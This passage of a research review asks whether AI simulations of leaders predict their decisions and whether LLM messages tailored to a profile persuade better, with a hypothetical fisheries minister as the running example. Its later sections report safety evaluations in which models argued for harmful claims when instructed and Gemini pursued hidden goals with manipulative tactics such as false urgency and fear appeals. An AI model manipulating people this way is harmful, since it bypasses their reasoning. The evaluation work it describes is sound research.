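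A second project had even more data on each person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), simulations built from it were about 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent after dividing by the participants' consistency. But in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a follow-up with new kinds of questions, simulations given all of a person's data scored 74.8 percent, those given only demographics scored 74.6 percent, and random answers scored 62.9 percent.

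The two projects' results probably differ because the survey questions in the first were closer to what the participants had talked about. Park and colleagues removed questions that the interview had asked directly, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. How people talked mattered much less. Accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent when a model reduced the transcripts to bullet points without the speakers' own wording.

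The private interview therefore contributed mostly facts about people's lives and opinions that they had no particular reason to hide. Public speeches are a poor source of these. The fisheries minister's forty speeches will repeat her official position on the catch, but they probably won't mention that her brother owns a trawler or that she privately doubts her department's stock estimates. An interviewer can also ask follow-up questions. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, wrote 32 questions to draw out personality. Interviews that took 34 minutes on average gave correlations of .43 to .52 with self-reports, close to those the same model had reached with an earlier version of the two-hour interview.

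*InterviewSim* (2026) uses archived public interviews as a substitute. Interviews contain more unscripted talk than speeches, but a politician talking to a journalist has far more to lose from a frank answer than a paid volunteer does.

### Sounding like the leader

Imitating a leader's style is a different task from predicting what the leader will do. Savoy (2025), in *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to write State of the Union addresses for six presidents from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden. Although the prompt included the president's real address from that year, the imitations were easy to distinguish from the originals. "We", "us" and "our" made up 8.3 percent of GPT-4o's words but only 4.2 percent of the presidents', and its tone was much more cheerful. Both models are now obsolete, and current ones may well be more convincing.

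Better imitation does not necessarily mean better forecasts. Helm and colleagues built a system that invented tweets for 100 members of Congress. For 16 of them, the invented tweets were as hard to tell from real ones as two batches of real tweets were from each other, yet the system's vote predictions were no better than the party rule. Predicting style can still be useful. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) simulates the questions that a particular justice might ask so that lawyers can rehearse, though even with realistic practice they still won't know how the justice will vote.

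A good imitation can also make a wrong forecast more persuasive. Kreutner and colleagues saw simulated politicians vote the opposite way from the real ones and justify it with plausible arguments that mentioned real details of the politicians' lives. An analyst questioning the CIA's simulated leaders could get an equally convincing wrong answer, with no vote yet on record to check it against.

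## Experiments on whether knowing the target improves persuasion

An analyst who can't forecast the fisheries minister's decision may still be able to help change it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders and found almost no difference on average, although results varied a lot between studies. The delegation can get a good general argument for the catch cut from any model without telling it who the minister is, so a profile of her helps only if it makes the argument more persuasive than the general one.

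An experiment needs four groups to measure whether knowing the target improves persuasion: one sees no message, one sees a generic message, one sees a message tailored to a correct profile, and one sees a message tailored to a wrong profile. Comparing the generic message with no message shows how persuasive the model is in general. Comparing the correct-profile message with the generic one shows how much using a profile helps, and comparing it with the wrong-profile message shows how much the profile's accuracy matters. Many experiments leave out the generic message, so they can't show whether a matched message helps or a mismatched one does harm.

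### Policy messages written by GPT-4

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) included all four groups. Its 8,587 American participants first reported ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four policy positions. For the tailored messages, it received between one and nine of the reader's attributes, or the same number of false ones, and adapted its arguments, tone and style to them. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for the position, compared with reading nothing.

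| Issue | Generic message | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The messages worked on most issues, but correct information about the reader did not make them more persuasive. On average, the generic message did 1.37 points better than the tailored one, a difference small enough to be chance. Judging by the reported significance tests, the true effect of tailoring could be between a loss of about 3.6 points and a gain of about 0.8. Each additional attribute about the reader raised the effect by 0.13 points, which could also be chance.

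On NATO, messages based on the correct profile did almost five points better than those based on the wrong one, but worse than the generic message. Without the generic group, this would have looked like a clear success for targeting. Every attribute in the wrong profiles was also false. A shuffled profile, taken from a randomly chosen stranger, would usually get a few attributes right by luck, such as the reader's sex or party, so the correct profile would probably have beaten it by less.

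Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for the result. The same argument for a policy may be the most persuasive one for nearly everybody. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what people with particular attributes believe. Or it may have written for a stereotype, such as the typical Democrat, and put off actual Democrats.

### Debates and conversations

A conversation gives a persuader more room to adapt than a single message does. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people join short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants'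 odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human who did not have it.

That comparison combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of the personal information. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were already 22 percent higher than a human's, although this could be chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives an increase of about 49 percent from the information. With only 150 debates in each GPT-4 group, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 percent to a little over 100 percent.

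It is also unclear how the information helped. GPT-4's personalised arguments closely resembled its other arguments on every feature of language that Salvi and colleagues compared, and human debaters given the same facts were not measurably more persuasive. The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 received incorrect profiles, so it can't show whether the facts had to be true or whether being told to use them just led GPT-4 to argue differently.

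*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalising a conversation. The simplest added the participant's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The other two trained models on such information along with nine demographic and political facts. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

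Other changes made a much bigger difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. That 2.26-point gain was about five times the gain from giving models information about the person. Some approaches based on psychological theory did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values.

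The gain of 0.43 points probably understates the value of adapting to a person, because the models without personal information could learn about participants as they talked. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and someone who opposes a policy will often explain why in the first reply. The figure mainly measures the benefit of knowing the person in advance. A delegation that will spend two days with the fisheries minister can learn about her during their conversations, but one that has to send her a single letter can't.

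The two conversation studies may not conflict, since the range for Salvi and colleagues starts close to zero. If they do conflict, the larger study deserves more weight on the average effect.

### Tailoring to personality

None of these experiments gave the model a personality profile. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that knowing a target's personality helps. The researchers ran three advertising experiments on Facebook, reaching more than 3.5 million people. They estimated users' extraversion or openness from their digital traces, then showed them advertisements written to match or clash with that trait. Matched advertisements got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

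A major strength is that clicks and purchases are real behaviour. But the percentages are the largest differences, not averages, and they can describe tiny changes. If two in every 10,000 viewers normally bought a product, a 50 percent increase would mean one more buyer for every 10,000 viewers. Social media companies also use software to choose who in an audience sees each advertisement, so two advertisements may reach different kinds of people even when the advertiser requests similar audiences.

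In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran live advertisements on Meta's platforms, written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 for four demographic groups. Even without instructions about whom to target, the personalised wording alone moved delivery towards the intended group by up to 8 percent. The personalised advertisements did not significantly increase engagement compared with generic ones, and some strategies reduced it in some groups. People's opinions of the advertisements in surveys sometimes differed from how users behaved when they saw them. Because the targeting was demographic, the experiment does not contradict the 2017 result about personality. However, the difference between survey opinions and behaviour raises doubts about evidence from ratings, which most of the newer personality studies rely on.

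Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, collected ratings from 1,788 people across seven sub-studies. In most of them, ChatGPT or an earlier model wrote versions of a message for people with different traits or values, and the researchers tested whether people preferred the version that matched them, such as extraverts preferring the one for extraverts. Of 33 such effects, 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked most consistently for openness and extraversion and never for agreeableness. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say in general whether the effects came from matched messages doing better or mismatched ones doing worse.

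Their last study did include generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people, each based on the person's most extreme trait. Participants rated the personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome 0.31 standard deviations more effective than the generic one and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For a pair of trainers, neither difference was significant, perhaps because shoes offer less to tailor to personality than a holiday does.

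These results also show the effect of using very good profiles. The profiles came from participants' own questionnaires, and when participants retook the questionnaire months later, the two sets of scores correlated at about .88. No remote profile in the studies of Facebook posts or interviews came close to that.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched readers' openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports three studies with 1,767 people in total, who rated personality-targeted political advertisements as more persuasive even when a popup warned them about the targeting. Neither paper shows that the advertisements changed how anyone voted or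 what they bought.

Researchers have studied messages written by people for much longer. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants in total, on motivational matching, in which a message appeals to the goals, needs or values behind a person's behaviour. For example, a charity might tell volunteers who want to meet people that they will make useful contacts, and tell those who want to help that their work benefits society. Matching was associated with greater persuasion (*r* = .20, or about 0.4 standard deviations). Other kinds of matching, such as using a spokesperson of the reader's age, usually have average effects below *r* = .10.

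The .20 average includes comparisons with messages that conflicted with people's motives, and these comparisons produced the largest effects. Effects were also larger when experimenters created a motive than when they measured an existing one, and larger when messages matched a person's circumstances than when they matched lasting differences between people. A personality profile relies on measured, lasting differences, so .20 is probably too high an estimate for messages based on one. An argument that fits the minister's current situation, such as an election in the autumn, may work better than one that fits her temperament.

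### The dispute over what counts as personalisation

Jacob Teeny and Matz argued in a letter that the four-group experiment had not tested tailoring fairly. They thought that GPT-4 had barely personalised its messages, and that a null result was to be expected from "simple sociodemographics" instead of rich psychological information. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the messages were barely personalised. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only about four percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would persuade someone somewhat like themselves.

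They rejected the second. Political scientists have known for decades that party, race, age and gender shape people's political views, and these are the facts campaigns actually have. They also pointed out that their study, unlike several that Teeny and Matz cited, measured changes in attitude in a large randomised experiment.

Other experiments don't clearly favour either side. Salvi and colleagues found a benefit with only six demographic facts, which is some evidence against the claim that such facts are too crude. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, which are much more individual than demographics, and still improved persuasion by less than a point, but reasons aren't personality traits either. Repeating the four-group experiment with questionnaire scores instead of demographics would test Teeny and Matz's explanation directly.

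Experiments that tailor messages to demographics alone can't show whether a psychological profile of the fisheries minister would add anything to her age, party and published reasons.

Tailoring can also fail because it changes a message's content as well as its style. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three studies with 618 people in China. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching messages to personality worked in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic, conscientiousness and vaccination.

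The smartwatch messages suggest why. The version for less open people described health monitoring, calls and mobile payment, while the version for open people called the watch "a creative extension of your individuality" and said less about what it did. On average, participants preferred the practical version. In the second study, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to mention the same core features in every version and vary only the style, and matching then worked across several traits and topics. That study used ratings and left the generic message out of the comparison. Still, GPT-4 may have given up its best argument to suit the reader on NATO and China too, which could explain why correct profiles did worse than generic messages on those topics.

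A persuasion plan for the minister could make the same mistake. If the strongest argument for the cut is that the fish stock will otherwise collapse, replacing that argument with an appeal to her legacy because she is "motivated by recognition" may make the plan less convincing.

### From digital traces to behaviour

In practice, a persuader has to infer the profile first, so errors in the profile add to any weakness in the tailoring. *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of both steps, covering 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science. In some studies, researchers inferred personality from digital footprints. In others, they tested how personality-tailored messages affected consumers.

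Perla and colleagues found that digital footprints predicted only about 5 percent of the variance in personality, a correlation of about .22, and that tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. They also found methodological problems throughout the research, and a study's rigour explained its reported accuracy better than the type of software or data did. Once they controlled for flaws in design and evaluation, the combined effect of inferring a personality and tailoring a message to it approached zero.

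This is the most relevant meta-analysis for remote profiling because its results include the effect of errors in the profile. It is evidence against the idea that a persuader can collect someone's posts, infer their traits and reliably change what they do. But an average near zero for consumers doesn't rule out a benefit when the profile is much better or the decision matters more to the person. The estimate of what flawless studies would have found also rests on a fairly small sample of 41 studies, split between two steps.

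A second meta-analysis is more favourable. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) combined 53 experiments on personalised advertising and found it generally more effective than generic advertising. They studied personalisation in a broad sense, so their result can be true even if tailoring advertisements to personality works poorly. For example, an advertiser can show running shoes to someone who has just searched for them without knowing anything about that person's personality.

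Teeny and Matz are more hopeful than Perla and colleagues. Their paper *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) defines personalised persuasion as tailoring a message to an individual's unique preferences and needs, which excludes much demographic targeting. Kellogg Insight's article about their work, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), reports that existing research generally finds individualised messages more effective than generic ones, and that demographic information may be too broad to help much. Teeny also expects progress from combining several traits, since most studies have targeted only one. Matz and colleagues tried this in 2024, but ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait in turn. Teeny says that highly personalised persuasion has not arrived yet.

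Much of the disagreement is about which evidence to count. Tailored messages often get better ratings when the persuader has the target's questionnaire score. Perla and colleagues ask whether tailoring changes people's behavior when the persuader has to guess what the target is like. Their question is closer to the delegation's problem, because an analyst with forty speeches has to guess and the delegation needs the minister to act.

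### The cost of a wrong profile

A poor profile can make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people had written the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite sort of person. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. Participants rated the posts and could donate from a ten-cent bonus.

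In the first experiment, with 658 people, readers rated GPT-4.5's wrongly personalised posts 0.34 standard deviations less persuasive than its generic ones. Correctly personalised posts did no better than generic ones. The second experiment, with 642 people, gave the same result. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4.5's posts averaged 4.94 when generic, 4.93 when correctly personalised and 4.55 when wrongly personalised.

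Wrong profiles did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of posts written by people. The model may have followed the profile more closely than the human writers did, which would make errors in the profile more obvious to the reader.

The donation results were less discouraging. In the second experiment, averaged over both kinds of writer, participants gave 13.7 percent of their bonus after a correctly personalised appeal, 11.1 percent after a generic one and 11.0 percent after a wrongly personalised one. A correct profile therefore raised donations, while a wrong one barely lowered them. In the first experiment, however, personalised appeals did not raise significantly larger donations than generic ones. The sums were also tiny, and a real profile is seldom wrong about everything, so these results may not carry over to larger decisions.

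A simple model shows how much an inaccurate profile reduces the benefit of tailoring. Let *T* be the reader's true trait and *M* the trait the message is written for, both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that tailoring changes the reader's attitude by

0.10 × *T* × *M*

standard deviations. If the persuader knows the trait perfectly, *M* equals *T*, and the average gain is 0.10, because the average of *T*² is 1. If the persuader has only an estimate that correlates with the truth at *r*, the average of *T* × *M* is *r*, and the gain is 0.10 × *r*. At *r* = .3, about what models achieved with Facebook posts, it falls to 0.03. On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is less than one point.

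An effect this small is also hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 standard deviations at the usual significance level, an experimenter needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups. A gain of 0.03 requires about 17,400 per group. Most experiments on personality could therefore miss the effect of a realistic profile.

The linear model may still be too kind to tailoring. It assumes that a message can never be too extreme for its reader, so a mildly extraverted person responds best to the most extraverted message available. More realistically, the message might lose force as it gets further from the reader in either direction. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the gain over a generic message written for an average person is

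0.10 × [*T*² − (*T* − *M*)²]

The average gain is again 0.10 with perfect knowledge, but it falls much faster as the profile gets worse. The table gives the average gain under both models, in standard deviations. "At face value" means the persuader writes for the estimated trait without adjusting it. "Toned down" means the persuader first multiplies the estimate by *r* to correct for error.

| Correlation between estimate and truth | Linear model | Distance model, at face value | Distance model, toned down |
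|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| .5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| .3 | 0.03 | -0.04 | 0.009 |

Under the distance model, a persuader who takes a profile at face value does worse than one with no profile whenever the correlation is below .5. Shrinking the estimate toward the average prevents this harm, but at a correlation of .3 it leaves less than a tenth of the original benefit. The ratings of GPT-4.5's posts seem to fit the distance model better, since wrong profiles lowered them more than correct profiles raised them, but the donations do not. Whichever model is right, a delegation with a weak profile should make only small adjustments to its best general argument.

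### What carries over to officials

The people in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers and social media users, and very little depended on what they decided. A fisheries minister, by contrast, has a public position on catch limits, advisers who will read the argument, and constituents who will remember her decision.

The debates run by Salvi and colleagues leave open whether a fixed position would protect a politician from personalised persuasion. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over an uninformed human was no longer statistically significant. But its estimated odds of persuading people were still 64 percent higher, and the range, from 15 percent lower to 216 percent higher, is too wide to show whether strong opinions made much difference. The participants also hadn't made promises to voters, as a politician may have.

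The minister's staff are probably a better defence. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were most persuasive when they packed their conversations with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A ministry has fisheries scientists whose job is to check such claims, while a volunteer has nine minutes and no reason to check. Staff also make tailoring harder, because the first reader of a message written for the minister's temperament may be an adviser with a different one.

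If the minister opposes the cut because voters in three fishing ports could end her party's majority, the delegation needs to know about those ports. This fits the finding by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues that matching messages to circumstances works better than matching them to personal differences.

A government also has advantages over the persuaders in these experiments. It can spend weeks studying one minister and learn far more about her than six demographic facts. It can also change its offer, whereas almost all of these experiments varied only the wording of a fixed proposal. A delegation that learns what the minister needs can add compensation for boat owners or delay the announcement until after the election. The small average effects of changing the wording don't show that knowing what she needs is useless.

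Field experiments on officials are more realistic, but they have seldom tested tailoring. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3 on the letters and had it write more. They sent more than 32,000 emails, written by students or GPT-3, to about 7,000 American state legislators. According to their account for Brookings, legislators answered about 17 percent of the students' emails, and the response rate for GPT-3's emails differed by only about two percentage points overall and not at all on three of the issues.

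Kreps and Kriner tested whether a model could imitate constituents, and even an early model nearly could. Their experiment provides little evidence about persuasion, because they measured replies rather than opinions or votes. A reply may be a standard text that an assistant sends to everyone who writes. They also compared letters written by humans with letters written by a model, not letters based on correct profiles of the legislators with letters based on incorrect ones.

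Two older experiments with human-written messages measured legislators' votes. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan randomly chose which state legislators received emails from supporters of a workplace smoking bill, and found that the emails made legislators more likely to vote for it. In New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 residents about a state spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen group of legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators voted much more in line with local opinion than the others did.

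Of these experiments, the New Mexico one comes closest to testing tailoring, because each legislator in the chosen group received information specific to their own district. But that information was about the legislator's voters rather than the legislator's character. Legislators in both states also have few staff and can rarely afford their own polls, whereas the fisheries minister's party has probably already polled the ports.

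## How persuasion and manipulation are tested now

AI companies and safety researchers run their own persuasion tests, mostly to decide whether a model is safe to release. Some tests measure propensity, which is how often a model tries to persuade or manipulate, and others measure efficacy, which is how much those attempts change what people believe or do. A model could put emotional pressure on everyone it talks to without convincing anyone, so a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

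Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count influence as rational persuasion if it offers facts and reasons the listener can weigh, and as manipulation if it bypasses the listener's reasoning. For example, telling the fisheries minister that the fish stock may collapse is rational persuasion if the estimates support it, but telling her she must sign tonight when she has until spring is manipulation.

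### Does the model try?

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o played the user, who initially disbelieved the statement, and another model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements fall into six equal categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, politically charged issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and clearly harmful acts such as violence.

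Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused on any of the politically charged ones. On the clearly harmful statements, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 out of 100 cases, although it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30 percent of cases. After Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it tried at least 93 percent of the time in every category of harm.

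All these models are now obsolete, and newer ones may refuse more often. But refusals on violence matter little to the delegation, because a cut in the national catch is at most a politically charged issue, and nearly all the models would argue about those. The test also measures only how readily a model tries to persuade when instructed to, so it can't show how often a model would manipulate someone unprompted.

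The judge model's labels matched the majority view of three human labellers 84 percent of the time. But when Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade with a particular strength on a 100-point scale, the judge did no better than chance at guessing the requested strength, though the models may have failed to vary their strength as instructed. Anyone who wants to use a model to tell good persuasion plans from mediocre ones should first test whether it can do so.

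### Simulated targets

Measuring success requires someone to persuade, and the cheapest option is another language model. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) created 1,000 simulated people, five for each of 200 topics. Each topic has a factual claim and checked evidence about it. A model writes five people who interpret the claim differently and gives each a history that explains why, including their experiences and the sources they trust. It also writes matching social media posts and a short public profile for each person, and a second model reviews everything for consistency.

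The histories matter because people can hold the same view for different reasons. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, two people find camping exhausting, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the driving and cooking. A better tent would answer only the first person's objection. The fisheries minister might likewise oppose a catch cut because she distrusts the stock estimates or because she fears for her party's seats, and the delegation would need a different argument in each case.

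The persuader has up to seven rounds to win over the simulated person. A judge model counts a success only if the person explicitly accepts the position with no conditions left. Zhuang and colleagues compared three methods: arguing directly, inferring the person's beliefs and desires before arguing, and repeatedly estimating the person's stance and adjusting the arguments. A DeepSeek model wrote all the persuasive messages, so the table's columns differ only in which model played both the simulated person and the judge.

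| Method | DeepSeek as target and judge | GPT-5 nano as target and judge | Qwen3.6 as target and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue directly | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Infer beliefs and desires first | 22% | 35% | 6% |
| Track the person's stance | 37% | 49% | 10% |

The methods ranked in the same order each time, so the benchmark may well be useful for comparing strategies. The success rates are much less informative. The same persuader using the same method succeeded with half of the simulated people when one model played them and a tenth when Qwen did. Zhuang and colleagues changed the target and the judge together, so Qwen's simulated people may have been harder to persuade, or its judge may have applied a stricter standard.

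Humans took part only by reading transcripts. Three computer science graduate students rated 400 of them and found the characters' personal reasons easier to recognise than those in an earlier benchmark. This is evidence that the characters are well written, but a believable character may still not respond to arguments as a real person would. A simulated target also holds its view for reasons that an author wrote down, and a persuader scores better on the benchmark by finding them. A real minister may conceal her reasons, or accept every argument in the meeting and then vote the other way.

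*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated reactions with real ones, using conversations from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and mark the replies that succeed. A judge model that read the whole conversation scored a successful one above an unsuccessful one about 96 percent of the time. When a simulated person's last reply replaced the real one, the figure fell to 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Leaving out the description of the person lowered it to about 61 percent. The simulation therefore captured only a little about how individuals react.

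Of these tests, Ψ-Bench comes closest to testing profiling. Its simulated clients discuss disputed opinions, psychological problems and everyday requests with a persuader, and a judge scores the persuasion on a nine-point scale. Han and colleagues tested two persuader models with no profile of the client, with the correct profile, with a wrong profile chosen to be as different as possible from the correct one, and with a profile that a specially trained model had inferred from the conversation so far.

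| Profile given to the persuader | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| Wrong | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| Inferred from the conversation | 4.26 | 5.05 |
| Correct | 4.80 | 5.30 |

Correct profiles helped here far more clearly than personal information did in the large experiments on people, probably because the simulated client was acting out the same profile the persuader had been given, whereas real people don't act from a written profile. Wrong profiles did little harm on average, but on everyday requests they cut Qwen3-8B's score from 4.12 to 3.02. The charity appeals that GPT-4.5 wrote for the wrong type of reader showed a similar effect.

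Han and colleagues also scored the inferred profiles themselves, by how similar their wording was in meaning to the correct profile. In debates, the trained model's profiles scored about 52.6 out of 100, which sounds half right. But the deliberately wrong profiles scored 47.3 on the same scale. The inferred profiles therefore covered only about a tenth of the distance between a wrong profile and a perfect one:

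(52.6 − 47.3) ÷ (100 − 47.3) = 0.10

Persuasion improved anyway, and Han and colleagues suggest this may be because a few relevant facts are enough. In a profiling test, a similarity score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the score a wrong profile would get.

### Ten thousand volunteers

Akbulut and colleagues tested efficacy on real people in nine studies with 10,101 participants, one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, read a set of cards. The cards, like the model, argued for one side. Participants then gave their opinion again.

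The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics on one group of participants. With another group, they gave it the goal without mentioning tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

Participants also had two chances to act on their opinions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus worth about three dollars. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, then could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

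Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the person started neutral or on the side the model or cards supported, and moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if the person started on the opposite side and crossed the middle. They report odds ratios, but percentages calculated from their counts are easier to read.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
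|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
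| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, the model did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, flipping them and winning signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. Its largest effects were in finance, where it also persuaded more people to stake their bonus. In health, it flipped more beliefs than the cards only when the researchers had told it to manipulate, and it had no detectable effect on behaviour.

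Part of the difference between topics comes from the cards. The finance cards, which imitated analysts' opinions, strengthened only 17 percent of beliefs, while the health cards, which imitated customer reviews, strengthened 58 percent, so Gemini was compared with a weaker baseline in finance. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the model's arguments from the effect of having a conversation at all. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, being able to ask questions may have helped people engage with the details.

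Talking to the model changed people's beliefs more than their behaviour. On policy, it raised the share of opponents who changed sides by 14 to 18 percentage points, but raised donations by less than three. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the donation figures include people who already agreed with the model. The donation result is more relevant to a delegation that needs the minister's signature, because signing is an action.

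Indian participants' outcomes also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most British-American comparisons showed no significant difference. A test on British volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would do with a minister from another country.

### More tactics, little more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a judge model look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of Gemini's responses when they told it to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only a goal. The version told to manipulate was not significantly more successful. It flipped 49 percent of opposing beliefs, compared with 46 percent for the other version, and the two won equal shares of donations.

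Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, and that testers have to measure both. This also means that much of the model's success on policy was probably ordinary persuasion. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't distinguish minds changed by a good argument from minds changed by a trick.

The results for the other two subjects, health and finance, complicate the conclusion. Telling the model to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs in health from 41 to 55 percent, and the share of strengthened beliefs in finance from 42 to 49 percent. Nobody counted tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulation caused the increases. In the health studies, participants also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable, more helpful and less repetitive, so the instruction may simply have made a dull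 conversation livelier.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly correlated with what people did. These results are correlational, and a model may well appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

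The tactic counts are rough. The judge model labelled about 95 percent of clear examples correctly but only 57 percent of difficult ones. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult examples, their agreement with the judge was only .15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement. These errors weaken any correlation between tactics and outcomes, so some individual tactics may matter more than the study could detect.

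Testing with simulated participants would have given a higher estimate of propensity. When instructed to manipulate them, the model used a tactic in 64.5 percent of its responses, more than twice the rate with people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the difference to how real and simulated participants talk. They also note that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real people were involved.

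### Company thresholds and European law

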